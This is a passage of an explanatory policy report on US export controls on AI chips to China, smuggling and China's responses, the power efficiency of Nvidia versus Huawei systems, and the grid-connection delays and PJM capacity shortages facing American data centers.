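The renting threshold of 12 million TPP is low, equal to about 760 H200s. That many chips would take about 15 months to train the hypothetical model from the start of this report. A frontier developer would want many times more, and Garcia Herrero notes that the limit covers almost any AI data center. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. A customer could still rent 700 chips in each of 20 unconnected data centers, but they would be far more useful for running models than for training a large one, which requires the chips to exchange data constantly.

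Recommendation systems, the software that selects what online shops and social media apps display, are exempt. This exemption may be hard to police, because the same chips could recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night. The rule covers only exports, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States.

News reports disagreed about when the rule took effect. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) has it taking effect immediately on November 16, and other accounts mention 90 days. By its own text, all of it took effect on publication in the Federal Register, which Morrison Foerster confirm was November 19. The 90 days apply only to data centers that already sold large amounts of compute to the restricted companies before that date. They have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a license,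 or they "face future export restrictions". New arrangements have needed a license since November 19. (Some goods already on their way had a separate 30-day grace period.)

The first effects were financial. Four loans worth $7.8 billion for Asian data centers ran into delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, though no deal had collapsed by late November, according to Faisal (2026, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*). A Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa (2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*) that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Nobody knows how much of the region's capacity serves China, but Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of operating capacity in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese links, or up to 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese.

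### Enforcement and smuggling

In a typical smuggling scheme, a company in a third country buys servers for a data center there and then sends them to China. The export papers look the same whether or not the servers stay in the third country.

The authorities can be slow to act, as they were with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that used Nvidia chips to serve Chinese customers from Southeast Asia. According to the American government's timeline, reported by ABC News, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June, when American agents and Singaporean officers inspected its sites. But the department did not blacklist the company and six related entities until November 24, 2026. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

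Megaspeed could legally rent the use of its chips to Chinese customers at the time, but not send them the chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that one of the blacklisted companies ran Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba. Investigators suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China itself, but establishing this for each server can take years.

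Any estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled into China is very uncertain. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000. If that is about right, smugglers brought more chips into China in 2024 than Nvidia sold there under license in the quarter to October 2026.

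Huawei also used other companies to order silicon from TSMC, which unknowingly made more than two million pieces for Huawei's Ascend chips, according to government officials who spoke to Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The tighter checks on chip factories should catch such orders. Senate bills would go further by having the Commerce Department track where AI chips are and by pressing the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking machines.

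### What China does in return

**China makes its own chips.** SMIC, a partly state-owned company in Shanghai, makes Huawei's AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Kessler had a reason to make the controls look effective, and Huawei's figure was a target, so actual output may well lie between the two.

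The number of chips is also a poor guide to their quality. Garcia Herrero rates Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT and a competing chip from Cambricon 55% to 75% below Nvidia's H100, which has been on sale since 2022. Matching one H100 therefore takes 2.2 to 4 of either chip. Nvidia's later B200 scores about 2.3 times as high as the H100, so matching one would take 5 to 9. The Chinese chips would also use more electricity for the same work. SMIC can't simply make more, because phone and car companies compete for the same production lines.

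The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may limit China's output of AI chips even more than SMIC's production capacity does. Huawei built up a large stock of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls. In September 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's main HBM maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for only 250,000 chips. Huawei has since announced its own HBM, and if it can make enough of it, these forecasts will prove too low.

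**China limits chip imports.** Beijing was slow to approve imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, which kept demand for Huawei's chips high. The delay also forced Chinese AI companies to use weaker chips or rent chips abroad.

**China restricts rare earth exports.** These metals are used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking, and China dominates their production. In April 2025 China began requiring export licenses for several of them, and the resulting shortages threatened factories in the United States and Europe (Ganglani, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, 2026). Later that year the two governments agreed to a truce, and each suspended some of its controls. The United States put off a rule that would have extended its blacklist to affiliates of listed companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)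 prolongs that delay to January 10, 2027, the day the truce expires.

Both governments can now seriously damage each other's industry, and this has probably made Washington more cautious, as Trump's comment about a "blow up" suggests. The bureau still published the November rule, just before the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction", but a truce that was due to expire within weeks gave both sides a reason to wait.

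### Do the controls work?

The controls have made advanced chips scarce in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Chinese companies also rent almost a quarter of their compute abroad, which they would not do if they had enough good chips at home.

China's lag in computing power is harder to measure. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the AI supercomputers in its database, and China about 15%. The database covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners had become more secretive. Epoch AI also counted machines by location, which leaves out the computing power China rents abroad. If 23% of the computing power China uses is abroad, its share by use would be about 19% (15 ÷ 0.77). These figures come from different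 years, but they suggest an American lead of roughly four to one.

New production is much more lopsided. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected that Huawei's AI chips would have 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire favors strict controls. His comparison leaves out China's other chipmakers, but it also leaves out Google and other American designers.

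A lead in compute does not translate directly into a lead in models. If compute doubled every year in both countries, a fourfold lead would equal two years of growth, yet Chinese models trail American ones by only months.

Supporters of the controls argue that the gap would close quickly without them. According to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, DeepSeek with 280,000 H200s would match xAI's Colossus 2, one of the largest American data centers, as it stood in March. With 100,000, it could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month. The paper also argues that nobody can separate China's commercial buyers from its military. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule as protection for "America's lead in the AI race" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

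The DeepSeek example assumes that one company gets all the chips. Actual shipments in late 2026 were perhaps 80,000 H200s for all buyers. Even if one company had received all of them, it would have had less than the example assumes. But the bureau approved 879,000 chips, so Beijing's caution limited shipments more than American policy did.

Critics answer that the controls speed up China's own industry, because every chip Nvidia can't sell leaves a customer for Huawei, whose income pays for better chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, argued that American companies would help hold back Chinese rivals by competing abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. James reported that Chinese chips had already taken over China's market by the time H200s arrived in August 2026.

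One reply is that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and set up a large state investment fund for chips in 2014. Another is that extra customers don't help Huawei much while SMIC's machines and the supply of memory limit how many chips Huawei can make, so the controls on machines and memory matter even if the controls on finished chips backfire.

The events of 2026 also weaken the idea that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on them. Washington offered H200s, and Beijing turned most of them away. Critics can fairly say that Beijing did so because four years of controls had taught it not to rely on American suppliers, though we can't test this. Whatever the cause, Washington cannot restore that dependence by issuing licenses alone, because Beijing also has to let the chips in.

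The critics have a stronger case over longer periods. Engineers who have to use Huawei's chips write software for them, which makes it easier for later customers to switch. Shortages also give Chinese companies a reason to develop the machines they can't buy. Press reports in December 2025 described a Chinese prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine and a government target of producing working chips by 2028. If China succeeds, even several years late, the strongest American control will become much less effective.

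The controls therefore seem to give the United States more time now but make Chinese industry stronger later. That tradeoff makes more sense if the goal is to reach superintelligence first than if it is to sell American technology abroad, especially now that the November rule has made American chips harder to get in five countries that wanted to buy them.

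## How electricity becomes computing power

A Chinese company that cannot buy the best American chips can run a larger number of weaker ones instead, if it has enough chips and electricity. How well this works depends on how much computing each country's chips can do with the same amount of power.

### From the grid to the chip

A large data center gets its power from a high-voltage transmission line, power plants on its own site, or both. Transformers in the site's substation lower the incoming voltage, which is usually more than 100,000 volts, and smaller transformers near the buildings lower it to a few hundred. If the supply fails, batteries power the most important equipment until diesel generators start. Plans for one of Anthropic's sites include 238 such generators, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

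Inside the server cabinet, or rack, power supplies turn alternating current into direct current, and converters beside each chip lower its voltage to about one volt. The current switches billions of transistors on and off, which is how the chip does arithmetic. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat.

An ordinary data center cabinet uses about 10 kilowatts (kW), and fans can remove the heat. A cabinet of AI chips uses more than 100 kW in a space the size of a large refrigerator, so it needs liquid cooling. Coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a separate loop of water, which carries it outdoors. Nvidia designed its newest cabinets to work with coolant as warm as 45°C. This means outside air can provide the cooling for most of the year in a cool place like Ireland, while a site in Arizona still needs refrigeration in the hottest weather.

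Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead. It is the total power a site uses divided by the power that reaches the computers, so a site with a PUE of 1.2 uses 120 megawatts (MW) to run 100 MW of computers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses a default PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. These are peak values, which limit how many chips a site can run. The electricity bill depends on the yearly average, which is lower.

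The AI chips share their cabinet with ordinary processors, network switches and pumps, which also use power. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that less than half of an AI data center's power reaches the AI chips.

### One gigawatt, two kinds of chip

Two formulas connect a site's power to its compute:

number of chips = site power ÷ (PUE × power per chip)

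compute = number of chips × speed per chip × share of time usefully employed

The power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by everything else in the cabinet. The last factor allows for chips that are waiting for data or idle after a failure. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) assumes that Huawei's chips reach 30% of their top speed while training is going well, and that training goes well 40% to 75% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 12% to 23%. The example below uses a PUE of 1.2, and 20% for both companies so that it compares only the hardware.

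Nvidia's current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 Rubin chips in each cabinet. Nvidia lists each chip at 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, and its engineering guide allows 227 kW for the cabinet at full power, or 3.153 kW per chip. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* lists a cabinet that holds 64 Ascend 950DT chips and uses about 100 kW. For the Nvidia site, the first formula gives 1,000,000 kW ÷ (1.2 × 3.153 kW) ≈ 264,000 chips.

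| 1 GW site | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Huawei Atlas 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, with its share of the cabinet | 3.153 kW | 1.563 kW |
| Top speed per chip (8-bit operations a second) | 17.5 × 10^15 | 0.92 × 10^15 |
| Number of chips | 264,000 | 533,000 |
| Top speed of the site | 4.6 × 10^21 | 0.49 × 10^21 |
| Useful speed at 20% | 9.3 × 10^20 | 0.98 × 10^20 |

Ostrovsky estimates that a recent frontier training run takes about 10^26 operations. The Nvidia site could complete one in 30 hours and the Huawei site in 12 days. Companies want far more compute than one such run needs because the final run usually accounts for less than a quarter of what they spend on model development, and experiments account for most of the rest.

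To match the Nvidia site, Huawei's would need 9.4 GW instead of 1 GW. Running the extra 8.4 GW all year would take about 74 TWh.

This ratio applies to 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek uses to train its models. On the same specifications, Huawei needs only 4.1 times the power for 16-bit arithmetic, and 2.4 times to move the same amount of data in and out of memory. Many existing sites use Nvidia's previous system, the GB300, whose cabinet draws about 135 kW according to the reseller OpenZeka. Huawei would need about 4.5 times the power to match the GB300 in 8-bit arithmetic.

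The example understates Huawei's power needs because it leaves out the communication cabinets. Techzine reports that a full Atlas 950 system has 32 of them, along with 128 cabinets of chips. Software is a larger disadvantage for Huawei. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 chip does eight to ten times as much useful training work as a 950DT, although its top speed is only about five times as high. If the software disadvantage were as large against Rubin, Huawei would need 15 to 19 GW.

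Nvidia advertises a denser layout of 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100 MW site, or 400,000 in 1 GW. Its software moves power between cabinets as demand changes, which is possible because they seldom all need maximum power at once. This works best for answering users' requests. Training keeps the chips busy at the same time, leaving less power to share, so 264,000 is the safer number for a training site.

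Real sites show a smaller gap because they contain older chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW of computers. It has 7% of the compute of xAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but about 18% of its power. Colossus 2 therefore gets about 2.6 times as much compute per watt. Shilov, in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, found a similar gap for an earlier Nvidia system, the GB200, which does 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as CloudMatrix. The equivalent figure for the newest systems is 4.1, so Nvidia's lead in efficiency is growing.

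### Is the price of power important?

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300, the chip in the GB300 system, costs roughly $40,000 and Huawei's 950DT about $20,000, though neither company publishes an authoritative price. The table spreads these prices over five years and assumes that the chips run continuously on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

| Per chip, per year | Nvidia B300 | Huawei 950DT |
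|---|---|---|
| Cost of the chip | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Electricity used, including cooling | 19,700 kWh | 16,400 kWh |
| Cost of the electricity | $1,970 | $1,640 |
| Electricity as a share of chip cost | 25% | 41% |

Ostrovsky shows that the average American electricity price has moved between 15 and 20 cents since 2000, after adjusting for inflation, but that average includes households, which usually pay more than big industrial users. At 20 cents the shares would double to 49% and 82%, which are no longer small, but the chip is only part of a site's cost. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to cost $32 billion, including its computers. At 10 cents, ten years of power for a 1 GW site, about the size of Abilene, would cost $8.8 billion.

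Cheap electricity does little to make up for a chip that is slow at arithmetic. Even with free power, Huawei's 950DT would cost more than twice as much per 8-bit operation as Nvidia's B300 with electricity included. When memory speed is the limit, as it often is when a model writes answers, the two chips offer about the same performance per dollar before electricity is counted. Electricity then makes Huawei's chip about 13% more expensive to own and run. Chinese industrial power bills are on average 30% lower than American ones, according to Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*, and a discount of that size would reduce the difference to about 3%.

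These figures suggest that getting power soon matters more than getting it cheaply. Suppose a company has bought 444,000 B300s for a 1 GW site, and the grid connection is a year late. The chips would lose about $3.6 billion in value while sitting idle. If temporary generators could run them for that year at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 10, the extra electricity cost would be $0.9 billion. xAI made a similar choice when it installed gas turbines and opened a 140 MW data center in 122 days.

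The argument is weaker if the expensive power is permanent. Paying double for five years would add $4.4 billion, about the cost of leaving the chips idle for 15 months. Delays also don't always leave chips idle. A company that knows its connection will be late can put off buying chips, and may end up with better ones. Using Rubins instead of GB300s would roughly double the 8-bit compute from the same connection. But a company that waits loses ground to its competitors, and that loss is hard to price. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, so a site that opens a year late is less than a third as large, relative to the largest site at the time, as it would have been if it had opened on schedule.

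### When more power can replace better chips

Extra power is useful only if there are chips to use it. Matching the 1 GW Nvidia site would take five million 950DTs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 in 2026. Even the 1 GW Huawei site would need more than a year's output.

For a training run of moderate size, though, more chips, power and time can make up for slower chips. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Huawei 950DTs could complete a run the size of Kimi K3's in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on how well the run went. The same number of Nvidia GB300s would need about five days. At the power ratings above, the Huawei chips would use about 110 million kWh, eight times as much as the Nvidia chips. At 10 cents per kWh, that electricity would cost $11 million, about 1% of the $1 billion cost of the chips.

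Some jobs are harder than others to divide among more chips. When a company runs a finished model for the public, separate groups of chips can answer different people without communicating. In training, the chips constantly exchange data, so one slow connection can hold up thousands of them. The 72 chips in a Rubin cabinet can each send 1.8 terabytes a second to the others at the same time. Huawei connects up to 8,192 chips, each of which can send 1 terabyte a second into the network, but messages between distant chips share links that can become congested. Engineers can reduce this congestion by keeping the heaviest traffic between neighboring chips.

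**Memory.** More electricity does not speed up a chip that is waiting for data. The memory in Huawei's 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 in the related 950DT. The 950PR is better suited to reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data, than to writing the answer. Adding more 950PRs would help, but each would still be limited by its memory.

Cunningham estimates that Huawei's 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300 when running models. That is hard to reconcile with the published power ratings. The GB300 is rated at only 1.2 times the power of the 950DT, but Cunningham estimates that it produces tokens about three times as fast. If both chips ran at their rated power, the 950DT would use around 2.5 times as much energy per token. Cunningham could still be right if the 950DT runs far below its rated power while generating text.

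**Reliability.** If each chip fails once every five years on average (an invented figure), a site with 264,000 chips has a failure every ten minutes, and a site with five million has one every 31 seconds. Engineers regularly save copies of the parameters so that they can restart from the latest copy, but a training run makes little progress if failures interrupt it too often.

Large training runs on Chinese chips have had mixed results. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei engineers, but went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a run. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, later reported training its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without having to restart from an earlier saved copy. Cunningham finds this technically plausible, but Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took or how much chip time it wasted.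 LongCat also performs far below the best models. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

### How much power the largest sites use

Models can run at many smaller sites instead of one huge campus. A single Nvidia or Huawei cabinet can hold Kimi K3, so a company could divide 1 GW among twenty sites of 50 MW. Distance matters little for most chatbots. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 13 thousandths of a second to get from Texas to New York, while a model takes around ten seconds to write 1,000 words. But Reuters reports that slow connections have made many remote Chinese data centers unsuitable for tasks that need an immediate response.

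Training a frontier model is easier in one place, where short cables join the chips and fewer connections can break. Companies can link several sites by optical fiber, and may have to if training runs keep growing. Ostrovsky notes that training could require 10 GW by the end of the decade, while the largest American power plant can produce about 7 GW.

Estimates of the power used by single training runs are rough. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs draw more than 100 MW, growing 2.2-fold a year, and expects them to reach 4 to 16 GW by 2030. At that rate, 100 MW would become about 5 GW in five years. In *Frontier training power draw*, Poleg finds from Epoch AI's records up to August 2026 that power draw has increased only twentyfold since OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, or about 1.65-fold a year. Growth may have been slower than the forecast assumes, or the records may be missing the largest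 runs, since leading companies seldom publish these details.

The largest campuses are easier to measure because their cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1,037 MW of power for computers, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 MW and Abilene with 824 MW. At a PUE of 1.2, New Carlisle would need about 1.24 GW in total when fully used. Epoch AI expects four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of these three is uncertain. A campus can run many jobs at once, so one training run may use only part of its power.

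Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW in 2028. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months. The record for compute has grown faster, which implies that compute per watt at these sites has risen by roughly 40% a year.

Huawei's Horinger site is much smaller, and Epoch AI projects that it will have 351 MW for computers in early 2028. That would be ample power for the 49-day run that Cunningham describes, because 50,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips need only about 78 MW before cooling.

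## Why American data centers wait for power

American companies can buy Nvidia's best chips, but they cannot run them until a site has electricity. A developer can build a large data center in one to two years. Getting a gigawatt of power to it often takes longer, because the developer depends on a utility, a regional grid operator, equipment makers and several levels of government.

### From a request to a connection

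Suppose a developer wants 1 GW for a campus in Ohio. It pays a deposit and applies to the local utility, which owns the wires. The utility's engineers add the campus to a computer model of the grid. They look for lines that would overheat on the hottest afternoon, and check that the voltage would stay steady if a power plant failed or the whole campus suddenly switched off. They then give the developer a bill and a list of upgrades, such as a substation or a new line. Once the developer signs a contract, the utility orders the equipment.

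Transformers often take the longest to arrive. Manufacturers build the large ones to order, and only one American company makes the special steel for their cores. In mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks, and at 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid.

If the region has too little generation, somebody also has to build a power plant, and most developers want one that runs on gas. GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had orders and reservations for about 80 GW at the end of 2025 and planned to build about 20 GW a year, so a new customer faced a wait of about four years. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that power plants that opened in 2023 had typically applied for a grid connection nearly five years earlier.

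Developers apply for permits at the same time. A county or city has to approve the site, which takes months, or years if residents object. Large on-site generators need an air permit, and federal law gives the permitting agency up to a year to decide once the application is complete. A long transmission line needs permission from every state it crosses.

Waits for a grid connection vary a lot by region, and the figures below are from 2024 and 2025. The longest wait is in northern Virginia, which has the world's biggest cluster of data centers. Dominion Energy, the utility there, told developers in 2024 that connecting the largest projects could take seven years.

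| Stage | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Utility's study of a large user | Several months to more than a year |
| Whole connection for a large campus | 1 to 3 years, up to 7 in northern Virginia |
| Large transformer | About 2.5 years |
| Large gas turbine | 4 years or more |
| Air permit for large on-site generators | Up to 1 year |
| New power plant, from application to operation | Nearly 5 years |
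| New long-distance transmission line | About 10 years |

Many of these stages overlap. If the study takes a year and the utility then orders a transformer, the site can open after about three and a half years, with the permits and the building finished in the meantime. A developer can save most of a year by reserving a transformer before the study ends, at the risk of paying for one that doesn't fit the final design.

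### Two separate lines

Developers of new power plants apply to the regional grid operator for a connection, under rules from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), while data center developers usually apply to the local utility, under rules that come mostly from the state. At the end of 2024, about 2,300 GW of proposed power plants and batteries were waiting for connections nationwide, more than the capacity of all the plants then running. Most of these projects will never be built; of the capacity for which developers requested connections between 2000 and 2019, only 13% was operating by the end of 2024.

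Regulators are trying to shorten the queue for grid connections. In November 2026, FERC approved rule changes meant to spare about 125 GW of projects in the Midwest from further delay (Howland 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*).

Data centers and new power plants wait separately to connect to the grid, and shortening one wait does little to shorten the other. If utilities connect data centers faster while new plants still take five years, the region runs short of electricity. If plants come online faster, a data center served by an overloaded substation still has to wait for more substation capacity. PJM Interconnection, which runs the country's largest regional grid, has no queue for large users. It relies on utilities to report them when it prepares its yearly demand forecast (PJM, 2026).

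### How much of the demand is real?

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that American data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. It projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, which is 37 to 66 GW averaged over the year. The International Energy Agency's 2025 forecast implies about 420 TWh in 2030. The Department of Energy assumed in July 2025 that data centers would add 50 GW of demand by 2030, and cited other estimates of 35 to 108 GW.

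These ranges are wide because nobody knows how many chips companies will buy, or how hard they will run them. Utilities' forecasts can also count the same campus several times. Suppose a company wants one 500 MW campus and applies to four utilities while it chooses a site. If each utility adds the request to its forecast, the forecasts will include a total of 2,000 MW for that campus. The Altoona Mirror's *Power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026) calls the three duplicates "ghost projects". The campus that gets built will probably also use less power than the company requested. PJM (2026) assumes 70% of the requested amount, or 350 MW here, unless the utility can justify more.

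Ohio provides a rough test of how serious the applicants are. In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio began requiring new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserved, whether or not they used it, for up to 12 years. Requests fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the lost demand may have moved to states with easier terms. Texas, for example, has dropped a planned non-refundable fee and extended its deadlines (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

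Chip production offers another way to check the forecasts. In 2025 the consultancy London Economics found that American forecasts for 2030 would require about 90% of the world's new AI chips to go to the United States, an implausible share. Environmental lawyers who oppose new gas plants commissioned the study, but its arithmetic is hard to dispute.

### PJM's shortage

PJM serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, including northern Virginia. It holds auctions in which power plant owners promise that their plants will be available in a future year, in return for capacity payments. Customers pay separately for the electricity itself. All winners receive the same price. At $325 per megawatt-day, 1,000 MW of dependable capacity earns about $119 million a year.

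The reserve margin is the amount by which capacity exceeds the forecast peak in demand. PJM sets its target so that shortages should occur on about one day in ten years. The figures come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026):

| Year (June to May) | Price per megawatt-day | Reserve margin | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 18.5% | 17.8% |
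| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | 14.7% | 20.0% |

Data centers do not explain all of this, because PJM also raised its target and, from 2025/26, counted power plants more strictly. But supply is slow to grow. In the July 2026 auction, PJM bought only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades and ended up 6,831 MW short (PJM, 2026).

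A shortfall of this kind raises the risk of blackouts but doesn't require PJM to cut anyone off. For the winter of 2026–27, PJM (2026) expects to have 182,426 MW available for a peak of about 147,500 MW, plus some exports. That leaves nearly 32,000 MW spare, less than the roughly 47,000 MW of plants that failed at the same time in a storm in December 2022.

Much of the shortage depends on data centers that don't exist yet. These data centers accounted for $6.2 billion of the $16.4 billion total in PJM's December 2025 capacity auction, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM targets data centre demand with 6GW backstop auction*. If some of them never open, households will have paid for capacity that wasn't needed.

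Small changes to the demand forecast can therefore have a large effect on the projected shortfall. After vetting requests more strictly in January 2026, PJM cut its forecast for the summer of 2027 by about 4 GW, which reduced that year's shortfall to about 2.6 GW, Utility Dive reported. PJM raised its forecast for 2036 to a peak of 222 GW.

PJM also plans an emergency purchase of new capacity, with contracts of up to 15 years. FERC suspended the plan for five months, and PJM now hopes to start on March 1, 2027 (PJM, 2026). PJM originally aimed to buy about 6,800 MW, but utilities have since lowered their forecasts, and analysts at the bank Jefferies think it may need as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). State consumer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor want PJM to delay the next regular auction, due in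 December, until it takes data centers out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

### New federal rules

In October 2025 the Department of Energy asked FERC to take charge of connecting large users to the transmission grid. FERC's orders of June 18, 2026 did not go that far (Sorg and Paullin 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). FERC found that the big grid operators' rules for large users appeared inadequate, and told the operators to defend the rules or fix them. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would write the rules itself if the operators failed (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

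PJM's board had already offered faster connections in January for power plants that data centers brought with them (PJM, 2026, *Results of the CIFP Process*). Data centers without their own generation could still connect, but PJM would order them to cut their demand in a shortage. In October, FERC rejected most of the plan for curtailing data centers because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

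On November 16 the grid operator PJM proposed to study power plants and large users together in a one-year review. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland 2026) reports that other operators concentrated on flexible demand and on users that bring their own capacity. Under a joint review, a data center campus could go beside a new plant, and both could avoid a grid upgrade. But if either project changed, engineers might have to redo the study for many others. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, Miller (2026) argues on behalf of corporate power buyers that the joint review would slow down both plants and users.

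### Bills and local opposition

Households pay for the same scarce capacity as data centers, so a shortage caused by one large user can raise everyone's bills. Howland (2026) reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that PJM's market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centers. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, projects that average household bills in the region could be about $70 a month higher by 2028 than before the surge.

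The monitor also found that data centers made up only 9% of PJM's wholesale costs in the first part of 2026 (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). The two figures are compatible because capacity is only part of the wholesale cost, and customers have yet to pay most of the charges from the recent auctions. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission also blames the closure of old power plants and the slow arrival of new ones.

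Opponents can stop a project without settling who is to blame. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, counted $98 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. By August 2026 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026) described an "adverse and worsening climate for local approvals of data centers". Developers can offer to pay for grid upgrades, and PJM wants large users to pay for its emergency purchase. These payments would address complaints about bills, but not those about noise, water or land.

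### Ways round the grid

Generating power from gas on site is the most common way to avoid the wait. Running 1 GW on simple gas turbines takes about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day, roughly 0.2% of American production, so the fuel is plentiful. The developer still needs a pipeline, spare turbines for breakdowns and an air permit. Smaller turbines and engines arrive sooner than large turbines, but usually burn more fuel per unit of electricity. In Memphis, xAI ran turbines before it had a permit. The county approved 15 in July 2025, after campaigners counted as many as 35 on the site and threatened to sue.

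Batteries are quick to install and can power a campus during the hours of highest demand. Supplying 1 GW for four hours takes 4 GWh of storage, but supplying it through a three-day cold spell would take 72 GWh. Batteries also need a source of power to charge from, so they help most where the grid is short of power for only a few hours at a time.

Restarting closed nuclear plants adds steady power at sites that already have grid connections. Owners have set out to restart three: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa and the former Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania. Together they would supply about 2.2 GW, and few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. Technology companies also buy power from reactors that are already running, but those purchases don't add to the total supply.

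Using less power at peak hours may be the cheapest option. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that existing American grids could take 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption. For a data center, that equals about 22 hours at full power. If idle B300s cost a 1 GW site $3.6 billion a year, 22 idle hours would cost about $9 million. In *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, Savalia (2026) expects customers who can cut their demand to get power sooner.

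The estimate covers whole regions and leaves out overloaded local lines, which may still need upgrades. Chatbot operators also can't easily turn away users during a heat wave. The operators could switch to backup generators, and the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) order of January 26 let PJM call on these as a last resort. But most of the generators run on diesel, and air permits limit how many hours they can run.

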